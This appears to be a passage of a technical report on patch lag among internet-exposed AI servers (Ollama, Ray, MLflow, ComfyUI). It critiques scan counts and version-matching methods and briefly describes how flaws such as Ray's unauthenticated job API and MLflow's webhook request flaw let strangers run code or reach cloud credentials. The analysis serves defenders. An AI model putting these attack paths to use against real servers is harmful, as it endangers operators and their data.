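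Malware Patrol's sample allows a rough estimate of the number that were really vulnerable. When Cyera published its advisory, the fix was 70 days old. In the June 2025 sample, at least 37.7% of servers ran a release that was at least 88 days old, and about 7% ran the newest one. If the mix in May 2026 was similar, then at least 37.7% of exposed servers were on a release older than the fix, and at most 93% were. Applied to Shodan's 25,000, this gives

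0.377 × 25,000 ≈ 9,400 to 0.93 × 25,000 ≈ 23,300

The range is wide, and its lower end may be too high if the one-time rush for R1 strongly affected the 2025 version mix. The CVE record also marks every release back to version 0 as affected, which may be too broad. But even the upper end is less than a tenth of 300,000.

### Counts since the disclosure

In principle, this flaw offers a cleaner baseline for measuring patching than CVE-2024-37032 did. LeakIX published its count of open servers in the same month as the fix, so nearly all of them must have been running a release that the CVE record lists as affected. A later count by the same scanner, limited to releases below 0.17.1, would give a usable half-life. Neither LeakIX nor the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that releases daily scan results for many other flaws, appears to have published such a count.

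The only count tied to this CVE appears to be on the page Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details*, from a company that rates organisations' security. It lists 1,233 observations in the United States and gives this as 32.92% of the total, which implies

1,233 / 0.3292 ≈ 3,745

observations worldwide. That is about one-eightieth of 300,000. But the page has no date and does not explain how Bitsight decides that a server is vulnerable, or whether one observation always means one server.

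Dividing this number by one of the totals for exposed servers to get an unpatched share would be a mistake, as the country figures show. LeakIX found 1,425 open servers in France in February, behind only the United States and China. France is not among Bitsight's ten leading countries, the last of which has 49 observations. Almost every French operator could have upgraded, but more plausibly, Bitsight's scanner doesn't reach the same machines as LeakIX's.

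The figures for the United States have the opposite problem. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7's scan on 10 November 2026 found 1,097 open servers there, so Bitsight's count of vulnerable servers would be 112% of all open servers.

Rapid7's scan took place more than eight months after the fix and was the best opportunity to count unpatched servers, but it examined only the lists of installed models. It found models from a bare IP address on 1,817 of the 7,675 servers, and models from temporary tunnels or throwaway storage sites on 1,721. Exploiting Bleeding Llama leaves a similar trace, because the attacker names the new model after the address that will receive the stolen data. But strangers can also make any open server, patched or not, download a model from such an address, and Cornelißen describes the entries as downloads of this kind.

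The model lists therefore cannot show how many of the servers were still vulnerable. One more request to each server, for its version, would have provided that number.

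## A survey of 63,243 live language-model services

Wang and colleagues did ask servers for their versions, and they covered 21 projects. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025, later revised), they found that 28,870 of 63,243 live services (45.6%) ran a release with at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Their sample is about five times as large as the largest Ollama version count.

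The researchers collected 529 flaws in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024. The scan used 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects. For each project, the researchers chose a fingerprint, a feature such as a page title or response header that identifies the program, and searched for it in the FOFA index. FOFA listed 353,211 matching services, of which 63,243 (17.9%) answered when the researchers contacted them. The researchers then matched the services' version numbers to the advisories.

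### Large differences between projects

The results for five projects account for nearly all the vulnerable services. Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for the rest.

| Project | Purpose | Live services | With at least one known flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGFlow | Answers questions from a set of documents | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for Ollama and similar servers | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
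| Ollama | Model server | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Dify | Builder for AI applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Gradio | Toolkit for demonstration pages | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| All others | Various | 16,505 | 688 | 4% |
| Total | | 63,243 | 28,870 | 45.6% |

The average of 45.6% doesn't describe any of these projects well. About two-thirds of the services running the first four had a known flaw, compared with about 5% of the rest, including Gradio. Open WebUI and Dify made up half of the live services and 72% of the vulnerable ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on which programs the researchers included and how many copies of each they found. If they had found twice as many Gradio pages, with the same share vulnerable, the overall rate would have been 42.9%.

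A remotely exploitable flaw may still require an account on the server. Open WebUI's API seems to be mostly closed to people without one. When Hou and colleagues sent requests without a password to 381 Open WebUI services in 2025, only two responded. Many of the unpatched 76% may therefore reject requests from anyone without a login.

Ollama's 68% is also consistent with the much lower shares, 8% or less, that LeakIX and FuzzingLabs found when they looked for particular old flaws. A server last upgraded in early 2025 is safe from Probllama but may have several flaws discovered later.

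### Why the share is not a measure of patch lag

Wang and colleagues counted a service as vulnerable if it had any flaw on their list. If each flaw affects every release before its fix, then every service running a release older than the latest fix counts as vulnerable. The percentage of vulnerable services therefore depends on how long ago that fix came out, which the percentage doesn't show.

In a hypothetical example, the operators of three projects all upgrade their servers at the same rate, and every upgrade installs the newest release. At any moment, the share of servers that have gone more than t months without an upgrade is 2^(−t/6), so half have gone more than six months and a quarter have gone more than twelve.

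| Project | Flaws fixed in the past year | Time since the latest fix | Servers with at least one known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 months | 25% |
| B | 12, one each month | 1 month | 89% |
| C | 1 | 1 month | 89% |

Project B scores far worse than project A, but counting only B's oldest flaw, which was fixed twelve months ago, would also give 25%. Project C has just one flaw and scores as badly as B because the scan happened to come soon after the fix. In practice, a project with many recorded flaws is more likely to have fixed one recently, so it tends to score worse.

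The same percentage can also result from very different upgrading speeds. Suppose that all Ollama servers were vulnerable when the latest fix came out and that they upgraded at a constant rate, with no newcomers. The half-life that fits a share of 68.3% is then

h = t · ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.683) ≈ 1.8 t

If the fix was one month old at the time of the scan, the half-life is less than two months, which would be quick. If it was a year old, the half-life is almost 22 months. We can't tell from the table of shares which half-life is closer to the truth.

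A program that few people have examined may also get a low score even if its installations are old, because nobody can match a server to flaws that researchers have not found or that developers fixed without announcing them. This may partly explain the 4% among the remaining projects, though their operators may also upgrade more often. The same doubt applies to Gradio.

Checking for many flaws at once also multiplies the effect of bad advisories, because one wrong version range is enough to flag a patched server. Suppose ten advisories each have an independent 3% chance of wrongly including a given release. The chance that at least one does is

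1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%

Real errors are not independent, and nobody knows how common they are for these 21 projects, but they can be serious for other software. The search engine Shodan used both version matching and a direct test for two flaws, and Huang and colleagues found that the two methods had no detections in common.

### Entries that no longer answer

About 290,000 of the services in the FOFA listing did not respond to Wang and colleagues. Search engines like FOFA record what their scanners last found, and a server may have gone offline or changed its address since then.

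In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is. They looked up 10,000 random internet addresses in several search engines and contacted the listed services themselves. The share of accurate entries ranged from 10% to 68% across rival engines, compared with 92% in Censys. More than a third of FOFA's entries were duplicates. The team works at Censys, which competes with FOFA, but its explanation that out-of-date data causes the errors is plausible, since engines with fresher data were also more accurate. According to Censys' *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data*, no rival engine had rescanned more than 25% of its entries within the previous two days.

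A second test by the same team, from August 2024, covered industrial control systems and included separate figures for FOFA. The team confirmed 27,200 (30%) of FOFA's 91,500 entries for Modbus, a protocol for controlling machinery, and 16% of its entries for fuel-tank gauges. Some of the unconfirmed entries were mislabelled rather than out of date. Even so, Wang and colleagues' 17.9% is within the range one would expect from FOFA.

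A server that doesn't answer a scan may still be running. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, ran 28 decoys for a year to study how such engines scan. They found that FOFA typically changes its scanning addresses every three months, which makes it difficult for operators to block. A research team that scans from a few fixed addresses is easier to block, and some firewalls will reject its requests. The true number of live services may therefore have been higher than 63,243.

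Contacting each service was still the right decision because it ensured that the versions were current. Skipping this step and applying the 45.6% to the whole listing would give 161,000 vulnerable services, more than five times the number Wang and colleagues found. Dividing the number of vulnerable services by the whole listing would understate the share, at only 8.2%.

A stale index can also distort the version mix among the services that answer. A server indexed several months ago can answer today only if it has stayed online at the same address, so short-lived servers drop out. Servers that appeared after the last visit are missing altogether. If new servers usually start on recent releases, the sample will contain too many old releases, and 45.6% will be too high. The index may also list some servers more than once, which changes the percentage only if vulnerable and patched servers are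 duplicated at different rates.

### Nine version numbers from 384 Ollama servers

Hou and colleagues, who also took their list from FOFA, wanted to know which functions strangers could use without a password. Testing all 320,102 services would have put a heavy load on other people's servers, so they drew a separate random sample for 13 of the 15 tools.

They chose each sample's size for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. For a tool with N listed services, the standard formula is

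n = 384.16 / (1 + 383.16 / N)

which gives 384 for the 155,423 Ollama entries and 188 for the 365 entries of Ray Serve, a tool for running models on a cluster. They then sent requests to the addresses in each tool's documentation. Of the 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) responded to at least one.

| Request to Ollama | Servers that responded | Share of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| List the installed models | 289 | 75.3% |
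| Download a model | 256 | 66.7% |
| Generate text | 220 | 57.3% |
| Delete a model | 109 | 28.4% |
| List the models in memory | 9 | 2.3% |
| Report the version | 9 | 2.3% |

The last row is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues read Ollama's version from the same address, /api/version, and must have succeeded with at least 5,534 of 8,103 live servers (68%), because they needed the version to match those servers to a flaw. In Hou and colleagues' sample, only 9 of the 309 responding servers (3%) gave a version, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

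Hou and colleagues think that operators had hardened their servers by closing off system information. This is hard to believe, because many more servers responded to commands that delete or download models than to requests for system information, and an operator restricting Ollama would surely start with those commands. The version number is much less useful to an intruder than the ability to run models for free.

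A fault in the test is more likely. Hou and colleagues also requested the list of models in memory, and again nine servers responded. They sent that request to /api/running, but Ollama's documentation gives the address as /api/ps, so an ordinary Ollama server should have returned an error. If the same nine servers responded to both requests, they may be machines that reply to any request, and the test may not have obtained a version from any normal server.

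Decoys could also explain the result. To keep an intruder busy, a decoy must list models and produce some text, but its author can easily leave out the version unless the decoy targets attackers who look for old releases. The high number of servers also supports this explanation. If 80% of the 155,423 entries were active, there were about 125,000 responding Ollama servers in April 2025, roughly six to nine times as many as Censys and Malware Patrol counted later that year.

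Hou and colleagues also found an odd cluster in the FOFA listing, with 6,206 services under a single domain name, nellasushi.es, on only two internet addresses. They suspect that someone reused the same installation template many times. The services could also be what Censys calls pseudo services, which are machines that respond identically on dozens of ports. Censys removed these from its own reference scan because even a few can skew the results.

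The two studies also disagree about how many listed Ollama servers were online. Only about 8% of the Ollama entries in Wang and colleagues' listing were live, a tenth of the 80% response rate that Hou and colleagues found. The two teams may have accepted different things as a response. If Wang and colleagues counted a server as live only when it gave a version, their 8% should be compared with the 2.3% in the table, not the 80%. Sampling error doesn't explain the remaining gap, since nine servers out of 384 are compatible with a true share of between about 1% and 4%. Differences in scan dates and search terms might explain it.

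Two responses from 381 Open WebUI services would suggest about 200 usable servers among the 37,242 that FOFA listed, while Wang and colleagues identified 12,097 vulnerable ones. These results don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues could also read versions from web pages, which works even on a server that rejects every other request.

### What unreadable versions do to a percentage

A missing version number leaves a researcher with a choice of denominators. Let L be the number of live servers, R the number with a readable version, and V the number of those with a known flaw. The share among readable servers is V / R. The true share among all live servers can be anywhere between

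V / L and (V + L − R) / L

because the unreadable servers may all be patched or all be vulnerable.

Hou and colleagues did not check their nine Ollama versions for known flaws. If six of the nine had been vulnerable, that would be 67% of the servers with a known version. The true share of the whole sample could still be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.2%, because the other servers' versions are unknown. Even the 67% would mean little, because with only nine servers, sampling error alone allows anything from 30% to 93%.

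Wang and colleagues' figures are much less sensitive to this problem. For Ollama, 68% is the minimum share among the servers they counted as live. If, say, 1,000 of the 8,103 had no readable version, the share among the rest would be 78%, and the true share would be between 68% and 81%. The share among readable servers is a good estimate only if hiding the version is unrelated to its age, and there are reasons to doubt that. Operators who put a carefully configured login page in front of a server may also upgrade more often, in which case the servers that show their version are the worse-maintained ones. But operators may also add a login page because upgrading is difficult, in which case scans miss the oldest releases.

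## Ray, where the main flaw had no patch

The version counts for Ollama and other projects compare a server's release with the one that fixed a flaw. This comparison is impossible for CVE-2023-48022, the best-known flaw in Ray, because no release of Ray had a fix for two years after the CVE was published in November 2023.

Ray is a free framework for running Python programs, mostly for AI, on a group of machines called a cluster. One machine, the head node, receives jobs and distributes them to the others. It also runs a dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, normally on port 8265. Programs can submit jobs through the same port by sending a command for the cluster to run. By default, Ray did not check who had sent the command, so anyone who could reach the port could run programs on every machine in the cluster.

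### A flaw or the intended behaviour?

On 28 August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) told Anyscale, the company behind Ray, about the missing login. Bishop Fox rated the flaw critical because a stranger could take over every machine in a cluster and read everything stored there. In a typical Amazon installation, the stranger could also try to steal the credentials that Ray uses to manage its machines. Ray had an optional mode that checked certificates, but even with it on, an operator could not give someone read-only access.

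In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale replied that running code on request is Ray's whole purpose. Anyone allowed to contact the dashboard is allowed to run code, so the operator must use a firewall or a private network to keep strangers away from the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login, but feared that users would rely on it instead of isolating their clusters. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

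Some people in the security industry accepted Anyscale's position. Protect AI, which had reported other flaws in Ray, did not call the missing login a vulnerability. Its bug-reporting platform closed two reports about it because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

Anyscale's argument works for a private network where everyone who can connect is allowed to run code anyway, but many operators did not set Ray up that way. According to Oligo Security, Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface, which leaves a firewall as the only barrier to outsiders. Oligo also spoke to industry experts who did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoys for AI servers, calls such exposure a predictable result of software that leaves isolation to the operator. Anyscale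 itself required a login on the clusters it hosts for customers, despite its worry about false security.

The CVE Program labels the flaw "disputed", which means that it takes no position on who is right.

### Without a fix release, the clock never starts

Until November 2025 there was no release with a built-in login, so no operator could be late in installing one. The unpatched share was 100% by definition, and a survival curve is no more informative. In the Kaplan-Meier formula, the number of upgrades that remove the flaw is zero at every date, so

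Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − 0 / nᵢ) = 1

however many servers disappear from view. A researcher could instead measure how quickly operators take their clusters off the open internet, though a scan cannot tell a newly firewalled cluster from one that is switched off.

Vulnerability databases still list affected versions, but they disagree on which ones. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions in Bishop Fox's report, as does Shodan's *CVE-2023-48022*. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU87915 Missing Authorization in Ray* lists everything up to 2.8.1 and recommends installing updates, which would not have helped. GitHub's advisory, available in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2, as does GitLab's. That was probably just the newest release when GitHub reviewed its advisory on 30 September 2025.

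The table applies these ranges to exposed servers with no firewall or login page in front of them.

| Release on the server | NVD and Shodan | Cybersecurity Help | GitHub and GitLab | Can a stranger run code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8.0 | Affected | Affected | Affected | Yes |
| 2.8.1 | Not listed | Affected | Affected | Yes |
| 2.40.0 | Not listed | Not listed | Affected | Yes |
| 2.51.0 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
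| 2.52.0, default settings | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| 2.52.0, login switched on | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |

If an operator upgraded from Ray 2.8.0 to 2.8.1, a count based on NVD would no longer include them, but their job interface would be just as open as before.

The "disputed" label can also hide the flaw from scanners. Oligo found in March 2024 that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not include this one. OSV now lists it as *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). The same tool could therefore miss the flaw in 2024 and report it in 2026 on an unchanged server.

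A scanner can avoid the problem by testing for the open dashboard instead of matching versions. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) describes a check that flags Ray dashboards that lack a login. The check doesn't measure patch lag, but it identifies servers that need attention.

### Four flaws that did get a fix

Researchers disclosed four other flaws in Ray in November 2023, and Anyscale fixed all of them. It released version 2.8.1 on 1 December.

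| Flaw | What a stranger could do | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Run commands through a dashboard function | 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-6020 | Read any file through the folder for the dashboard's static files | 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-6021 | Read any file through the log function | 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Make the server send web requests to other machines | 2.8.1 |

These flaws have a version threshold for the fix, so their patch lag is measurable in principle. The threshold may be slightly off for two of them. Shodan's *CVE-2023-6019* and GitLab's *CVE-2023-6020* (2023) both give 2.8.1 as the fix, but Anyscale says that two of the four fixes were already in Ray 2.8. Bishop Fox lists 2.8.0 as affected by the other two flaws, so the early fixes were presumably for CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6020. If so, a scan with a 2.8.1 cutoff wrongly counts servers on 2.8.0 as vulnerable to those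 two flaws.

Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of the danger to exposed clusters. If a server accepts jobs from anyone, a stranger can submit one that reads the files, whether or not the server has the fixes. Anyscale used the same reasoning to call the four problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

### From 315 servers to 230,000

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were using open Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency, and named the campaign ShadowRay. A second report, in November 2025, gave a far higher figure for exposed servers than the first.

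| Date | Source | Figure | Does it separate versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo | "Thousands" of exposed servers | No |
| 28 March 2024 | Censys | 315 hosts | No |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 servers | No |
| Undated | Positive Technologies | About 2,100 "vulnerable instances" | Possibly, at 2.52.0 |

In 2024, Oligo did not give an exact number of compromised servers or describe its method. It reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which may be the same machines counted two ways, since a cluster contains many servers.

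Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found only 315 hosts with an exposed dashboard, and could not determine their versions from outside. Of these hosts, 77% also had an exposed login page. Ray itself had no login page, so these belonged either to a program in front of the dashboard or to something else on the same machine. If they all protected the dashboard, only about 72 hosts were open. That is hard to reconcile with hundreds of compromised clusters, so probably either Censys missed many hosts or most of the login pages protected something else.

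Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) give the 230,000 figure in *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's second report. They write "more than 230,000" in one place and "over 200,000" in another, where they attribute the number to their own scans, but their chart captions cite Shodan. They do not publish the search query, and they acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots. One caption describes a tenfold increase, which implies at least 20,000 servers at the start, but the text puts the earlier number at a few thousand.

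Other counts make 230,000 very doubtful. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys found about 183,000 addresses for 43 AI tools combined in October 2025, a month before Oligo's report. If Ray was one of the 43, which is unclear, it cannot have had more servers than the whole group. Otherwise, Ray alone had more exposed servers than 43 other AI tools together, which is hard to believe of software for computing clusters. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues had found just 365 entries for Ray Serve, one component of Ray. Shodan's totals for Ollama also varied more than a hundredfold within a few months that year, so a change in how Shodan recognises Ray could explain much of the apparent growth.

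The 2,100 in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* refers to a later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which affects all releases before 2.52.0. This is the only figure tied to a version threshold, but the page gives no method for it. Every Ray server ran an affected release until 2.52.0 came out, so if the count dates from around then, it covers roughly all the exposed Ray servers the scan could find. That would be less than 1% of Oligo's figure.

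### A login that operators have to switch on

Anyscale announced Ray's built-in login on 21 November 2025 (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). It arrived in Ray 2.52.0, which Anyscale dates to 26 November, 729 days after the CVE. Every request must contain a token, a long secret that all machines in the cluster share.

The login was off by default, although the announcement describes it as "opt-out", which would normally mean that it is on unless someone disables it. Ray's documentation page *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026, and operators had to set RAY_AUTH_MODE=token to turn the login on. An operator who upgraded without changing the settings still had an open cluster.

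This default briefly had its own CVE. The entry, reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*, called the default insecure. The organisation that issued the CVE later withdrew it at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, and the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. No CVE therefore covers 2.52.0 specifically for leaving the login off.

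Anyscale is changing the default in stages:

| Release | Default |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token login available |
| 2.52.0 | Login available but off |
| 2.59 | On for clusters that a Python script starts on its own machine; a head node started from the command line uses it only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | On for all clusters unless the operator disables it |

The exception in 2.59 matters because operators of long-running clusters often start the head node from the command line. If there is no token, Ray 2.59 logs a warning and starts the cluster without requiring a login. From 2.61, the same command fails until someone creates a token, according to the development version of Ray's documentation. Operators can still remove the login requirement by setting RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled.

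The 2.61 default may not have arrived yet. Ray 2.55.0 came out in mid-April 2026, so the three releases after 2.52.0 took about 47 days each. At that pace, 2.61 would come out around January 2027.

Unlike Ray's main flaw, CVE-2025-62593 has a patch, released in version 2.52.0. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that the flaw let a malicious web page send commands through a developer's browser to a copy of Ray on the same computer. On 17 August 2026, 264 days after the patch, CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave US federal agencies three days to act. The patch gives a clear date from which to measure patch lag, but internet scans miss most of the machines at risk because the attack works on developers' laptops that outsiders can't reach directly.

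For exposed clusters, a scan would have to record both the release and whether the server accepts a harmless request without a token. Let u be the share of exposed clusters on 2.52.0 or later, and a the share of those with the login switched on. If nothing else protects them, the share still open to strangers is

1 − u · a

If 60% had upgraded and a quarter of those used the login, 85% would still be open, but a version count would show only 40% as out of date. No published scan from 2026 appears to give either number for Ray. Since March 2024, Anyscale has offered operators a tool for finding open ports, and it said in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) that it may use the results to learn how common exposure is. But the tool covers only clusters whose operators run it, and it cannot determine whether an open port requires a login or even belongs to Ray.

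## MLflow and ComfyUI, where version numbers reveal only part

MLflow and ComfyUI pose different problems from Ray, where a scanner has to find out both the release and whether the operator switched on the login. MLflow's developers have repeatedly fixed similar flaws, so a server that is up to date in spring can be vulnerable by summer. ComfyUI's version number covers only the core program, but many serious flaws are in add-ons that operators install separately.

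### MLflow's repeated fixes

An MLflow server stores the results and models of training runs and a record of which model is in use, according to *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) by CrowdSec, a company that tracks attacks. It also holds credentials for file storage, a database and often the machines that train the models, so an intruder who can read its files may get into several other systems. The server returns its version at the address /version.

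In March 2023, the security company Protect AI disclosed CVE-2023-1177, a flaw that let strangers access files on an MLflow server. GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), dated 24 March, lists releases before 2.2.1 as affected if operators run the server themselves and don't restrict who can contact it. Protect AI's *AIØD* also describes a related flaw, CVE-2023-1176, which the developers fixed only in 2.2.2, so servers upgraded to 2.2.1 still had it.

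Someone reported a way to bypass the first fix on 27 March, three days after the advisory, according to the vulnerability database Vulners (2023). The developers released 2.3.1 a month later to close what GitLab calls a "very similar" flaw. An operator who installed 2.2.1 on the day of the advisory therefore needed another upgrade within 34 days.

| Release | Release date | Flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|
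| 2.2.1 | Between 2 and 24 March 2023 | CVE-2023-1177, access to files |
| 2.2.2 | Between 2 March and 27 April 2023 | CVE-2023-1176, a related flaw |
| 2.3.1 | 27 April 2023 | Access to files despite the first fix |
| 2.9.2 | About December 2023 | Several critical flaws |
| 3.10.0 | 20 February 2026 | CVE-2026-2652, a login that protected only part of the server |
| 3.15.0 | By 17 August 2026 | CVE-2026-64849, requests to internal addresses |

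The first two dates are ranges because only the releases around them have firm dates. *MLflow 2.2.0 released!* (Zumar, 2023) announced the preceding release on 2 March. MLflow's release notes for 2.9.2 mention "several critical security fixes", which is more warning than Ollama's users got for Bleeding Llama.

The table is far from complete. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another error in how MLflow handles file paths, which let attackers run code without a password. CrowdSec mentions CVE-2026-2614, a flaw from the same period that let attackers read files. Researchers were still finding the same kind of mistake three years after CVE-2023-1177.

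### A login with a gap

CVE-2026-2652 affects servers where the operator turned on MLflow's login. In a common setup, the login protected the older functions but left some newer ones open, including those for running jobs. The operator saw a password prompt and had good reason to think the server was closed. A scan for missing passwords would probably count such a server as protected, while a version check would correctly count it as unpatched. The fix makes little difference for a server with no login.

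The CVE appeared on 15 May 2026, 84 days after the release that fixed the flaw. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on 20 July, 150 days after the release, but it had not looked for attacks before 24 June. Over 17 days it saw 352 attempts from 129 addresses. These counts of attacks and attackers don't show how many servers were vulnerable.

Operators had much less time to respond to CVE-2026-64849. The flaw is in the function that tests webhooks, which are messages MLflow sends to a web address when something changes. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), strangers could use the function to reach internal addresses, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) dates the record to 17 August. SecurityWeek quotes the security company watchTowr, which saw attacks within hours of the CVE's assignment. An operator who installed 3.10.0 on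 the day it was released was unpatched again within 178 days.

Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that this fix, too, followed an earlier one that attackers could bypass, the webhook protection added in 3.10.0. OffSeq's record of the earlier webhook flaw, *CVE-2026-2393*, lists only releases before 3.9.0 as affected. A scan using this range would miss servers on 3.9, which did not yet have the protection.

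For CVE-2026-2652, the error is probably in the other direction. GitHub's advisory lists 3.11.0 as the first safe release, but CrowdSec says 3.10.0 contains the fix. Shodan's *CVE-2023-6018*, on a flaw that let strangers overwrite files, lists the affected version as "N/A", and the official record for Probllama has the same gap.

### The same upgrade schedule, a different unpatched share

The effect of frequent fixes on the unpatched share is easy to estimate. Suppose someone installs the newest release every six months, and security fixes come out at random times at an average rate of μ per year. At a time s after an upgrade, the chance that no new fix has come out is e^(−μs). The average over the whole interval k between upgrades gives the share of time in which the server has every available fix:

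(1 − e^(−μk)) / (μk)

If a server takes three months on average to patch any single flaw, it lacks at least one fix 21% of the time when one fix comes out each year, and 68% of the time when six do.

A server that nobody upgrades also collects more flaws over time. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, the survey of 21 projects, counted 133,411 combinations of a service and a known flaw across 28,870 vulnerable services, an average of about 4.6 flaws per service. The share of servers that are unpatched doesn't show how many flaws each one has. For example, a scan on 1 September 2026 for MLflow releases below 3.15.0 would have grouped a server running 3.10.0 with one still running 2.2.0, from March 2023.

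A full list of versions would separate the two, but nobody seems to have published one for exposed MLflow servers, even in 2025 or 2026. The only total dates from 2023, when Protect AI reported over 800 exposed MLflow servers on the search engine Shodan, without a breakdown by version. The later survey of 21 projects found 688 vulnerable services outside its five main projects, which is a loose upper limit on the number of vulnerable MLflow servers it found.

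### ComfyUI's separately installed parts

ComfyUI users build an image-generation process from nodes. The core program comes with a basic set, and other developers publish more as custom nodes. Snyk's *Don't Get Too Comfortable* describes installing custom nodes by copying their code into a folder or by using ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on that handles the installation. Each add-on has its own developer and releases, and an operator can upgrade the core without upgrading any add-ons.

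An open ComfyUI server's /system_stats endpoint gives visitors the core version and details of the operating system, memory and graphics card, but not the versions of the custom nodes or the Manager. This omission is serious because, as Hou and colleagues point out, ComfyUI's add-ons have had several severe flaws, including some that let strangers run code.

The Manager itself had such a problem. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026), releases before 3.38 kept their settings in a folder that ComfyUI made available over the web. On an exposed server, a stranger could read and change the settings, for instance to lower the security level. Version 3.38 moves the settings to a folder that only ComfyUI 0.3.76 and later can protect. With an older ComfyUI, the new Manager switches to its strictest security level and blocks new installations until the operator upgrades ComfyUI.

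The fix therefore needs two upgrades, and /system_stats shows only one of them.

| ComfyUI core | Manager | State of the server | What /system_stats shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3.76 | Not installed | Not affected | Old core |
| Below 0.3.76 | Below 3.38 | Vulnerable | Old core |
| Below 0.3.76 | 3.38 or later | Restricted until the core upgrade | Old core |
| 0.3.76 or later | Not installed | Not affected | New core |
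| 0.3.76 or later | Below 3.38 | Vulnerable | New core |
| 0.3.76 or later | 3.38 or later | Fixed | New core |

A server with an old core could be in any of three states, and so could a server with a new one. A scanner that also checks for the Manager can narrow this down a little. Among servers with the Manager, those running a core below 0.3.76 cannot have the complete fix, and the others may or may not have it. If 40% of these servers run a core below 0.3.76, then between 40% and 100% of them lack the complete fix.

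To narrow this down, the scanner would need the Manager's own version, which requires a separate request. Custom nodes in general often have no version to request. ComfyUI can list the installed nodes, but their names do not show how old the code is. A copy of a node's folder made in 2024 may look identical to one made last week.

Patch lag itself also needs a slightly different definition here. If the fix came out at time T, and the operator upgraded the core at time C and the Manager at time M, the lag for the complete fix is

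max(C, M) − T

or zero if both upgrades came before T, which is impossible for the Manager. Suppose an operator installs the new Manager after three days but leaves the core on an old release for another three months. The lag is then about three months, even though the part with the flaw was up to date almost at once. In the opposite case, the operator keeps the core current and forgets the Manager, and every scan of /system_stats shows a well-maintained server.

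MLflow's version numbers are much easier to reuse when a new flaw is disclosed. If a researcher had recorded them for all exposed servers in June 2026, they could have used that list in August to count how many had been running a release with the newly disclosed webhook flaw. A list of ComfyUI core versions would be of little help with the next add-on flaw.

### From 15,219 ComfyUI listings to 17 versions

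Few ComfyUI services reveal even their core version. Hou and colleagues sent requests to a random sample of 375 of the 15,219 ComfyUI services in their FOFA listing. They obtained system information, including the version, from 17 of them (4.53%) through /system_stats. If the sample is representative, about 690 of the listed services would reveal their version, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 430 to 1,090.

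Two other requests returned the list of interface extensions on 35 servers and the detailed list of nodes on only 6. These differences are odd, because an ordinary open ComfyUI server should answer all three requests. They may have come from timeouts, or from the team counting only responses that it considered a confirmed security risk.

Hou and colleagues also report that 41.28% of the servers with open system information accepted outside connections without a login. No whole number of servers out of 17 gives this percentage (7 would be 41.18%), so it may come from a different group. They did not publish the versions the 17 servers ran, and 17 servers would be too few to reliably estimate the share left unpatched.

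Most of the 15,219 listings were probably not usable ComfyUI servers. ComfyUI was one of the programs that appeared repeatedly in the suspicious clusters of services under a single domain name. The security company UpGuard (2025) found a similar problem on Shodan in June 2025. Its search returned about 2,800 results, and about 800 of them were login pages. Many of the other 2,000 were honeypots, required a login or did not work. UpGuard found 93 addresses that allowed access without a password. Of these, 28 timed out when loading the page and 5 looked like honeypots, which left 60.

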